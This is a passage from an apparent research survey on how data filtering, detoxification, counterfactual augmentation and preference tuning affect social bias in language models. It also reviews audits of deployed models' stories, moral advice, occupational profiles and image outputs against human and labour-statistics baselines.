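The simplest filter is a blocklist, which discards any page or sentence containing a listed word, whatever the context. A toxicity classifier is trained on comments that people labelled as abusive or harmless. It scores each text, and the developer discards texts that score above a threshold. A quality classifier is trained to distinguish a reference collection, such as Wikipedia and published books, from random web pages. The developer keeps the pages that most resemble the reference collection, so this filter comes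 closest to selecting for typicality.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend not to disclose their filtering code or its results. Outside researchers therefore mostly test public filters or rebuild old ones.

### Whose text filters discard

The best-documented case is C4, a cleaned collection of web pages available with or without its blocklist filter. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that the blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. Much of the deleted text was harmless. In a sample of 100,000 deleted documents, only 31% were in largely sexual clusters, and other clusters dealt with medicine, law or politics.

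C4's blocklist made African American Language rarer in the dataset, but it was not the main reason the dialect was rare. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) found the dialect in 0.11% of C4's documents without the blocklist and 0.07% with it. Even in RedPajama-v2, a web collection with little filtering, the share was only 0.18%. Of the 16 newer automated filters tested in the paper, 13 were also more likely to remove African American texts than White Mainstream ones.

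Both studies identified the dialect with the same classifier, which had learned from tweets, and its errors are large. Three native speakers checked a sample of the C4 texts it had picked out. They found features of the dialect in 45% of texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 50% to 60%, and in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and artists' names. The native speakers also judged stereotyped texts to be more common in the version of C4 without the blocklist, so the list removed some caricatures along with authentic writing. (Their agreement about what counted as a stereotype was no better than chance.)

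*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the quality classifier used to filter training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and applied it to articles from US high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. Where local home values were twice as high, the average score was one percentage point higher, and all the school and area characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Opinion pieces that used "I" or "you" scored about 5 points lower than others, while reliable and unreliable news sources scored the same. The filter seems to reward a conventional tone and subject more than accuracy.

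Whether filtering removes more mentions of women or of men depends on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier matched names on web pages to people in Wikidata, a public database, and ran seven filters over the text. C4's blocklist removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. Toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of the mentions of any group, though usually a larger share for women than for men. But a quality classifier that used pages popular on Reddit as its reference removed 33% of the mentions of Western women and 45% of the mentions of Western men.

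In the doctor example, the blocklist's rates would change a 70:30 split to 70.4:29.6, and the quality classifier's rates would change it to about 66:34. By this count, filtering explains very little of the shortage of women in training text, and its largest effect is to increase women's share. However, the count covers only people famous enough for Wikidata, and removing a mention of a woman often doesn't remove a counter-example. Among Western women, the occupation that the blocklists and toxicity classifiers removed most was pornographic actor, and a model can't learn about female surgeons from those mentions.

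*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Within that set, C4's blocklist flagged 61% of sentences mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. It flagged 77% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. Because the set excludes sentences that no filter flagged, these percentages don't mean that the blocklist deletes most sentences about women. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they read, but that figure probably overstates the filters' general error rate because the researchers oversampled sentences on which automated systems disagreed.

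### What removal does to a model

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports a direct test of what a model fails to learn when text is deleted from its training data, which counts of the deleted text don't show. The researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, then trained the same design on three versions of C4 without the documents that scored highest for toxicity. The strictest version kept 22% of the documents.

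Filtering reduced the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 unprompted attempts from 16% to 4%. But the filtered models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, and the effect was larger for some groups than others. The original model had predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses (a measure of prediction error) of 3.412 and 3.414. After filtering, the loss rose more for the sentences about women. It also rose more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English.

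This is good evidence that removing text can create or widen a gap between groups. It is weaker evidence of bias amplification as defined here, because a model can predict sentences about actresses poorly and still write about actresses as often as they appear in its training data. The strictest filter also removed most of the corpus, and the experiment had no control model trained on an equally small random sample.

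Detoxifying a finished model can have similar side effects. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied several methods to GPT-2, including one that uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it generates text. With this method, perplexity roughly doubled on harmless tweets in White-aligned English but rose 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier's training data, in which text that mentions minorities or uses their dialect was too often labeled toxic. The model lost some of its ability to handle these subjects even though nothing had been removed from its pretraining text.

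### Adding toxic text on purpose

The usual case for filtering assumes that cleaner data make a better-behaved model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding toxic text to pretraining data. They trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on a fixed amount of C4 (about 20 billion tokens) plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive language. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, with two training runs at each level.

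They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text and shifts the activity toward the harmless side while the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. ToxiGen's prompts concern 13 demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts consists of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. The last two columns show prediction loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

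| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
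| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the model that had seen 4chan was more toxic, but after every treatment it was less toxic than the clean model. The benefit peaked at 10% to 15% 4chan text, and above that toxicity began to rise again.

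Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's predictions more than the clean model's, so the fairest comparison is between treatments with similar losses. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model gave losses of 2.85 and 2.88. At these settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. The DPO result is more convincing, because toxicity fell sharply on both sets with almost no extra loss.

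Li and colleagues attribute the result to how models store concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has separate internal directions, so rare concepts share directions with unrelated ones. Suppressing toxicity then damages the unrelated concepts too. In a toy model with four internal dimensions, the overlap between a rare pattern and the others shrank as the pattern became more common in the data. In the OLMo models, simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity also detected toxicity slightly better after training on 4chan data.

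The experiment used 4chan posts, which are close to the opposite of counter-examples, and it measured toxicity rather than stereotypes. But it does show that a base model's skew is a poor predictor of its skew after post-training. A speculative analogy is that a model might need to be trained on plenty of stereotyped text before a developer can steer it away from stereotypes.

The scores also call for some caution because they come from Perspective API, an automatic rater that reacts to identity terms. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Perspective API scored some outputs from the most strictly filtered model as probably toxic, and 30% of those outputs contained the word "gay". A steered model could therefore lower its score partly by not mentioning the groups in ToxiGen's prompts.

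### Manufacturing counter-examples

Developers who lack counter-examples can generate them automatically through counterfactual data augmentation. They copy sentences that mention gender, reverse the gender in each copy, and train the model on both versions. "The nurse finished her shift and called her husband" becomes "The nurse finished his shift and called his wife". If they do this for every such sentence, "nurse" appears equally often with "her" and "his".

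Partial swapping gives intermediate results. If 70 of 100 sentences about doctors use "he", adding a swapped copy of every sentence produces an even split, while adding swapped copies of a random third produces 60:40. By the earlier calculation with γ = 2, a third might be enough to stop tuning from raising the share of "he" above the original 70%. Because the originals stay in the data, swapping can't move the mix past 50:50. It is therefore unsuitable for an occupation in which women are 80% of the workforce but only 60% of the people in the text, since it would move the text further from the workforce.

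Careless swaps also produce ungrammatical or false sentences. "Her" must become "his" in "her shift" but "him" in "called her", so the program has to analyse the grammar. After a swap, "She gave birth in March" is almost never true, and "Marie Curie shared the prize with her husband" is false. A developer can exempt names, medical facts and history, but each exemption leaves some of the original skew in place.

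Gender swaps are more complex in languages with grammatical gender. In Spanish, "la enfermera cansada" (the tired nurse) has to become "el enfermero cansado", which changes the article, noun and adjective. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) cites separate work on languages with rich morphology, where words change form in this way.

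Even a grammatical swap changes only the words on the list. If biographies of female nurses emphasize kindness and those of male nurses emphasize technical skill, swapping a female nurse's biography produces a description of a kind man. This may be useful as a counter-example to a stereotype about men, but it doesn't resemble a real male nurse's biography, and the model still learns little about actual male nurses.

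Models also may not learn the intended lesson from a counter-example. In *Counteracts*, Zhang, Rayz and Pradhan (2023) placed single counter-examples in the prompts of seven small models from the BERT and GPT-2 era. Before asking a model to fill in who works as a nurse, they inserted either "The man worked as a nurse" or "The nurse can be a male". The responses of two model families, ALBERT and RoBERTa, depended more on whether the inserted sentence had the same form as the question than on what it meant. The BERT and GPT-2 models followed no clear pattern. Reading one sentence in a prompt is very different from training on millions, and current models are far more capable, so this result only raises the possibility that a model trained on counter-examples would learn the sentence template and little else.

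### Adversarial examples and adversarial objectives

Developers can also train a model on better answers to adversarial examples. This concentrates effort where the model fails, but these failures are weak evidence of how often the model fails in normal use.

Adversarial debiasing has a similar name but changes the training objective and leaves the data alone. A second model, the adversary, tries to guess a protected attribute such as gender from the first model's internal representation of a text. The first model trains to minimise

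task error − λ × adversary's error

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose the first model assigns professions to biographies, and the adversary can guess the person's gender 90% of the time. The first model can lower its total by discarding clues to gender until the adversary does no better than a coin toss, provided that this doesn't cost too many errors about professions.

The objective is awkward for a model that writes text, because the model needs to keep track of whether a story's main character is "he" or "she". It is also in tension with Li and colleagues' explanation of their result, which is that a model is easier to control when it represents the unwanted concept clearly. Success would also provide no evidence about missing counter-examples, since the training examples would not change.

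### Tuning on better and worse answers

Preference tuning can pair a counter-example with the stereotype it contradicts. Feng, An and colleagues (2025), in *C2PO*, built 15,388 preference pairs. GPT-4o wrote sound reasoning for each question, then rewrote it to rely on a shortcut, such as assuming that a doctor is male. Some pairs targeted statistical shortcuts rather than stereotypes, such as favouring an answer for its position or length.

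Their method measures how far the sound answer is ahead:

gap = β × (average log-probability per token of the sound answer − the same for the biased answer)

and trains the model to minimise

−λ × ln σ(gap) + (1 − λ) × max(0, δ − gap)²

where σ converts the gap into a number between 0 and 1. The first term resembles DPO, and its influence fades once the sound answer is comfortably ahead. The second keeps pushing until the lead reaches a chosen margin, δ. Feng and colleagues argue that DPO stops too early and leaves a model that still leans on the stereotype when a question is hard.

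On Llama 2 13B, the method reached 97.5% accuracy on BBQ, compared with 50.4% for DPO and 86.8% for CPO, another preference method. Its bias score was 3.6, compared with 5.6 for DPO and 5.8 for CPO. But some of the training pairs also came from BBQ, so these figures mainly show that the model learned to answer the kind of question it was trained on.

The method's results were weaker on tests from outside the training sources. On StereoSet it scored 67.2%, against 64.0% for CPO, and with a second model the two tied at 60.1%. On WinoBias, where the model must decide which of two people a pronoun refers to, every method scored between 48% and 51% on both models, which is what guessing would give. A model that always followed the stereotype would also score 50% if half the sentences went against it, so these scores don't show that any of the methods helped.

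DPO does better in some other work. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) describes using it to tune three models on GenderAlign, a set of 8,000 dialogues, each with a less biased and a more biased reply. Gender bias fell on questions that the accompanying text didn't answer, even when the system had first given the model stereotyped documents. The improvement was smaller when the text contained the answer, as one would expect, because a model that finds the answer in the text is less likely to rely on a stereotype.

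The type of answer that replaces the stereotype also matters. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) reports how often models gave anti-stereotypical answers on BBQ before and after several treatments. SFT raised the share from 28% to 39% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 36% to 45% for DeepSeek 7B and from 26% to 39% for Qwen3 8B, but hardly changed it for three other models. DPO lowered the share in five of the six models. A form of RLHF with a safety component produced the largest rise, from 11% to 47% for Mistral 7B.

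A higher share of anti-stereotypical answers is not always an improvement. When a BBQ question doesn't give enough information to answer it, the correct response is to say so, and an anti-stereotypical guess is as unfounded as a stereotypical one. Part of the rise after SFT could therefore be overcorrection, which audits of deployed models also find. Similarly, the lower shares after DPO could mean either that the models stopped guessing or that they returned to stereotypical answers.

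### How far the gains carry, and what they cost

Nearly all the tuning results come from short answers to questions about people, which are weak evidence about stories or biographies. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, BBQ scores stayed steady while political opinion shifted widely. A fair test of whether the effects of tuning carry over to stories would be to tune a model on question-and-answer pairs and then count the men and women in its fiction.

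It is also uncertain whether reducing bias about one attribute reduces bias about others. A gender swap leaves race, age and dialect unchanged, and nothing in the method would make a model fairer about them. Feng and colleagues' training pairs already covered many kinds of stereotype, so their results can't show whether learning about one attribute helps with another. Biases about dialect may be particularly hard to remove. *Aligning to What?* (2025) examined covert bias, which a model shows in response to how someone writes rather than to a stated race. Llama 3 and Mistral started with very different patterns of this bias, and post-training changed neither pattern much. Feng and colleagues did not test languages other than English.

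The loss of general ability varies widely. With the strictest toxicity filter, the 1.4-billion-parameter model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, GRPO reduced bias but lowered general ability from about 77% to 67%. They report that their own method preserved it. Training on a small, targeted set of pairs therefore seems to reduce general ability less than cleaning an entire corpus, at least for the narrow behaviour that the pairs teach.

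### Whether missing counter-examples are the cause

Amplification can occur even when counter-examples are plentiful. Leino and colleagues found it in data split 50:50, and one of the opposing-opinion experiments produced it when 40% of the answers went against the majority.

A lack of counter-examples is also not sufficient to cause amplification, because a base model predicts best when it matches the split in its training data, even a very lopsided one. If every doctor in the training text is a man, a model that always writes "he" does not amplify the bias. Readers would still get a badly distorted picture of the profession, but the distortion would come from the data.

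A shortage of counter-examples can still make amplification more likely, because the model has less text from which to learn the rare case. The shortage also makes it harder for raters or GRPO to correct the bias later, so developers have good reason to add counter-examples early, even if a shortage didn't cause the bias.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of having too few counter-examples. Toxicity filters remove counter-examples along with much other text, and preference tuning teaches a model how to answer as well as showing it exceptions. A cleaner experiment would delete the biographies of male nurses from one copy of a corpus and an equal number of randomly chosen nurses' biographies from another. Researchers would then train the same model on each copy and compare how often it uses "she" for nurses with how often its training text does. If this gap were no larger for the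 model trained without the male nurses' biographies, the shortage of counter-examples would explain more skewed output but not amplification.

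## Audits of deployed models against a baseline

Outside researchers can send a commercial model the same request thousands of times and count the answers, but they can't retrain it with and without counter-examples. The count shows amplification only if they can compare it with a baseline that doesn't come from the model's output.

### What an audit without a baseline can show

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest audits of bias in stories, has no such baseline. It collected about 650,000 short stories from 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. Three language models then read each story and recorded the character's other attributes.

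The researchers measured association with a ratio called lift:

lift = share of characters with attribute B among those with attribute A ÷ share with attribute B among all characters

If a model gives 10% of all its characters a job in finance, but 30% of its Jewish characters, the lift is 3. The researchers kept the 1,580 associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. A panel of 247 people in the UK then rated how harmful each one was. Every model produced 20 to 45 associations that the panel considered harmful. Twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters with finance, and all 23 linked non-binary characters with the arts.

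This is strong evidence of bias, but it can't show amplification, because lift compares a model's Jewish characters with the same model's other characters. Suppose human writers with the same prompts also put 10% of all their characters in finance. If they put 15% of their Jewish characters there, the model amplifies the stereotype, and if they put 40% there, the model dampens it. The model's lift is 3 in both cases. Lift can also miss a bias completely. A model that made every character a man would have a lift of 1 for men in every group.

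The panel also judged whether each pattern was common in real life, but its yes-or-no answers don't provide a baseline figure to subtract from the models' results. Finding a proper baseline would take a lot of work because researchers would need human writers in each language. The stereotypes depended on the language of the prompt, and about half of the harmful results for a given model appeared in at most two of the ten languages.

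Better scores on standard tests did not predict less bias in the stories models wrote. Le Jeune and colleagues report that Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 answer nearly every question on BBQ correctly, yet both produced harmful associations in their stories. Newer models have since overtaken these two, and audits of social bias generally lag behind releases. The studies with human or labour-market baselines described below mostly tested models from 2025 or earlier.

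### Animal stories by models and by people

*Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) has the baseline that StereoTales lacks. The researchers gave six models the start of a story in which a talking animal says "I must go to the river" and arrives there, and asked for up to three more sentences. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and the prompt did not indicate its gender. Other versions replaced the river with a farm, a kitchen or a store. The researchers collected 23,800 stories, 50 for each combination of animal, setting and temperature.

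The human stories came from an earlier survey by *The Pudding*, an online publication, in which 1,327 people completed nearly the same text. Software identified which pronouns in the model stories referred to the animal. The last column below gives the share of animals called "she" among those called "he" or "she", calculated from the published percentages.

| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
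|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All models, all settings | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| All models, river only | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 8% |
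| People, river only | 46.7% | 39.9% | 13.4% | 25% |

People already favoured male animals by three to one, and the models favoured them more strongly. In the river setting, the only one used in the survey of people, 92% of the models' gendered animals were male, compared with 75% of people's, an amplification of 17 percentage points. Across all settings, the models' share was 95%, but the survey provides no matching baseline for that figure.

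When the neutral stories are counted too, models wrote fewer male animals than people did in the river stories (31.6% against 39.9%) and far fewer female ones. The models therefore didn't add male characters overall. Finkley and colleagues write that models were six times less likely than people to create a female animal, but this figure uses all four settings. For the river stories alone, the factor is just under five.

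*The Pudding* recruited a self-selected human sample through social media and email, offering a chance to win merchandise. Among participants who gave their gender, women outnumbered men. Participants also saw a cover story about a study from the 1980s, meant to keep them from thinking about gender. A more representative sample might write fewer female animals, but the feminine share would have to fall by two-thirds to match the models, so it would probably still be higher than theirs. The software's errors also make little difference. In a check of 200 stories, it found every female animal but labelled some others as female, so the true feminine share for the models may be lower than reported.

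Random sampling is an unlikely cause. Changing the temperature made little difference, and most of these models default to a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

Finkley and colleagues suggest that developers trained the models to prefer neutral language as a safeguard against bias, and that this eliminated female characters while leaving many male ones. They didn't compare any model before and after such training, so this is a hypothesis. It has some support, because cats and birds were the animals that people most often made female, and in the models' river stories 89% of cats and 99% of birds had no gender. If the models use neutral language mostly for those animals, this removes more potential female characters than male ones.

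Dogs are harder to explain by neutrality. The models left dogs without a gender less often than people did (36% against 43% in the river stories), yet only 19 of 3,400 model stories across all settings had a female dog. People made 12.7% of their dogs female. The models also show no clear pattern. The most neutral, OLMo 3, came closest to the human balance among gendered animals, while the two least neutral were among the most one-sided. So neutrality can't be the whole explanation, and the models seem strongly biased toward male animals when they assign a gender.

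The preference for male animals doesn't carry over to stories about people, so an audit of one type of story is poor evidence about another. OLMo 3 wrote more than three male animals for every female one, but in the experiment by Gadhia and colleagues, the same model family made most kinds of workers female more often than they are in US labour statistics. Developers have much more reason to work on stories about doctors and engineers than on stories about animals.

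### Moral choices

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with people on moral dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They studied omission bias, the tendency to prefer doing nothing even when acting would have better results, which has no obvious connection to social groups. Their preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes a first study that gave 22 realistic dilemmas to GPT-4, Llama 3, Claude 3 and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models either gave advice or answered as if they were participants.

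In dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, the models usually endorsed inaction. The study's human participants showed the same bias less strongly, so this result fits the definition of amplification. In dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than the participants.

A second study, with 490 participants, changed the wording of the questions. A model that answers "no" to "Should I report my colleague?" should, to be consistent, answer "yes" to "Should I stay silent?" Cheung and colleagues found that most models, with the exception of GPT-4o, tended to answer "no" to both, so the advice depended on the phrasing. The omission bias remained after the rewording, which was a useful check because a model that simply tends to say "no" would appear to favor inaction whenever the question was about acting.

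People didn't share the preference for "no", so the models introduced it rather than amplifying a human bias. The same may be true of omission bias in more ordinary situations. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a third study, which used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum, such as whether to help a roommate. The models showed both biases, and human participants showed neither. Whether omission bias counts as amplified or newly introduced therefore depends on the dilemmas chosen.

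In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) had already found a similar exaggeration after asking GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 whom a self-driving car should save. The models' choices broadly matched people's preferences, such as saving humans over pets, but were more uncompromising. This may partly reflect how such tests present the options. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' answers, and they conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements don't hold up. Cheung and colleagues tested rewordings directly, which makes their results more credible, but an answer that depends on format is still weak evidence of what a model prefers.

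### Comparisons with labour statistics

Most audits of occupational stereotypes use official statistics as a baseline because they are free and cover many jobs. Older audits mostly found that models exaggerated the differences in these statistics. Gadhia and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kotek, Dockum and Sun, in which language models exaggerated the gender differences in the US workforce when resolving ambiguous pronouns. Findings were already more mixed by 2024. A study by Spillner, cited by Finkley and colleagues, found that ChatGPT's stories over-represented women in typically female jobs but also in some typically male ones.

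van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, ran a much larger comparison. They asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium to "generate a profile" of a US worker in each of 41 occupations, and repeated each request 10,000 times (1,000 for DeepSeek). The models had to state a gender and an ethnicity. The researchers compared the resulting 1.5 million profiles with US labour statistics for 2023.

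In the typical occupation, most models gave nearly every worker the same gender. The share was 100% for DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% for GPT-4, and 89% for Gemini. Real occupations are much more mixed. This severe loss of variety resembles what happens when a model always picks the most likely word.

The models usually produced mostly the gender that is the majority in the real occupation, but in 27 of 164 combinations of model and occupation (16%) they produced mostly the other. In 20 of those 27, the occupation is mostly male and the model made it mostly female. Women are 23% of US chefs, yet all four models made most chefs women. Gemini made 85% of software developers women, compared with 20% in the workforce. A model's output can therefore be as one-sided as the argument about typical data implies, yet favour the less typical group.

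Van der Linden and colleagues separate two effects. A shift moves every occupation towards the same group, while exaggeration pushes occupations further apart. For example, if women hold 20% of one job and 80% of another, a shift might produce 30% and 90%, and exaggeration might produce 5% and 95%. All four models exaggerated gender differences, though Gemini did so only slightly. The direction of the shift is uncertain. Women's share was 6 points too low when the researchers pooled the models, but 7 to 11 points too high in three of the four models taken separately.

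In OLMo 3, female characters also became more common while the ranking of jobs stayed stereotypical. The rise that Gadhia and colleagues found after SFT continued through DPO and the final stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. By then, the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those in the base model. Compared with artists, the odds were 8 times as high for secretaries and less than a hundredth as high for carpenters. Lower temperatures also made female characters more common, because sharpening favors the majority and women were already the majority in the model's stories.

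The results for race fit less well with the simple argument that models enlarge whatever is most common. The White share was 31 points below the official figure on average, even though White workers are the majority in most US occupations. The Hispanic share was 17 points above the official figure and the Asian share 12 points above, while the share of Black workers, already a minority, was 9 points below. Some individual jobs do show clear amplification. Hispanic workers hold roughly half of housekeeping jobs, but their share was about 48 points too high across the models, and Gemini made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic.

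The models dampened the gender pay gap. Across the occupations with enough data, men in the US earned a median of $7,592 a year more than women in the same job. Three of the four models gave men and women identical salaries in the typical occupation, and Gemini left a gap of $750. These profiles would be a poor source for studying the pay gap, even though most people would probably prefer a world with salaries this equal.

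Image generators have tended to overrepresent men. *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports that women are 48% of US scientists but only 1% to 18% of the scientists in generated pictures, which turns a slight male majority into a very large one. Women are 46% of cleaners but 8% to 20% of those in the pictures. Women are also 92% of hair stylists, but one version of Stable Diffusion drew stylists as women only 31% of the time, reversing the real majority.

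A more recent dataset, *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), reports that Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations when the prompt gave just the job title. The right baseline is the number of those 67 occupations that have a female majority, not women's 47% share of US workers, which weights each job by how many people do it. The 11 occupations drawn as women mostly matched the workforce. Seven are majority-female, one (newscaster) is majority-male, and three have no published figure.

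### When prompts don't match the training data

Unlike most image generators, Stable Diffusion has public training images and captions, so researchers can compare its output with its own training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, did this for 62 occupations and found that much of the apparent amplification came from the method of comparison.

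"The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation" used four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", to generate 500 pictures per prompt and job. It compared these with 500 training pictures whose captions mentioned the job. Amplification was the distance of the women's share from 50% in the generated pictures, minus the same distance in the training pictures. For example, women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones, so the distance grew from 25 to 40 points, an amplification of 15 points. The average was 12.57 points, excluding jobs where the majority gender differed between the training and generated pictures.

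People write captions differently from prompts, in that they tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Suppose the training data contain 20 pictures of female mechanics and 80 of male ones. Removing every picture whose caption states a gender leaves about 6 women and 56 men, so the share of women falls from 20% to about 10%. A model that perfectly matched the remaining pictures when prompted with just "mechanic" would draw women about 10% of the time. Compared with all 100 pictures, it would seem to have amplified the bias by about 10 percentage points.

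The real data behaved in much the same way. Among training pictures of engineers whose captions didn't mention gender, women were 10%, exactly their share in the generated pictures. Seshadri and colleagues then brought the captions and prompts closer together in several steps, with these average results for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Comparison | Amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Short prompts against all captions naming the job | 12.57 |
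| Short prompts against captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Short prompts against the most similar captions | 6.76 |
| Short prompts against the most similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions used as prompts, without gender words | 2.05 |

The figure of 0.68 is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of those captions state the person's gender and the model followed such instructions 98% of the time, which leaves almost no room for amplification. The figure of 2.05 is a better test of amplification when the prompt doesn't specify gender. Some amplification also remained with the short prompts. With the closest matching, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". The objection therefore accounts for most of the amplification in this model, but not all of it.

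Someone who types "engineer" gets a smaller share of women than the training pictures of engineers contain, whether or not training enlarged the bias. The gap alone doesn't show that it did, because a model that copies its data faithfully can produce the same result when a short prompt selects the most stereotypical part of that data.

The same problem should affect text. Writers may write "a female engineer" or "a male nurse" when they think the gender is worth mentioning, but a typical audit prompt uses only "engineer" or "nurse". Thaler and colleagues' counts from the training text of OLMo 7B include sentences in which the writer mentions a woman's gender because she is an exception. Some of the modest amplification they found could therefore come from this mismatch. A closer comparison would be limited to passages that introduce the worker without stating a gender, and would count the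 pronouns that follow.

For most commercial language models, nobody outside the company can make even the rough comparison, because the training data are secret. Outside auditors can't tell whether such a model exaggerated its training text or copied the part that resembles the prompt. That is a good reason to prefer human answers as a baseline, since people and models can be given the same words. The animal stories come close to that standard. Labour statistics also avoid the need for training data, but a gap between a model's output and the workforce could come from the data, the training or the prompt.

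### The same answers from different models

Statistical bias is easy to notice when a request is open-ended and many answers would be equally good. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues took 100 such requests from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they analyse in detail. They measured how similar the answers were by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A similarity score near 1 means two texts are almost the same.

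Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

For comparison, randomly paired answers to different requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. The distinction is important because two answers about time will be more alike than an answer about time and a product description, regardless of who wrote them.

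*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) sought a fairer comparison by using pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. A real effect therefore remains, but it is two or three times the expected level, a much smaller gap than the random pairs suggest.

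In the re-analysis, the river metaphor still appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models, and in 90.2% of the older answers that Schaeffer and colleagues obtained from the original researchers. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and people have long compared it to a river. The newer models amplify this preference by about 20 percentage points if 60% of people would choose a river, but dampen it if 90% would. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to measure the human rate with a small survey, but dropped the results because they suspected that a language model had written most of the replies.

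Asking the model to act as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas didn't clearly increase, and the researchers didn't test whether the metaphors were good. The model can still produce less common answers, which is consistent with the idea that tuning makes them rarer without removing them.

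Jiang and colleagues also asked whether feedback could be part of the cause. They collected 25 human ratings per answer and compared them with scores from reward models and from language models acting as judges. The scores matched human ratings less well for answers that people considered about equally good. If a reward model gives such answers different scores, tuning will make one of them more likely for no good reason, as the formula for RLHF implies. But the weaker match is partly to be expected from any judge, because the answers differ little in quality. The result also doesn't show that the reward models gave higher scores to the more typical answer.

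### Character names

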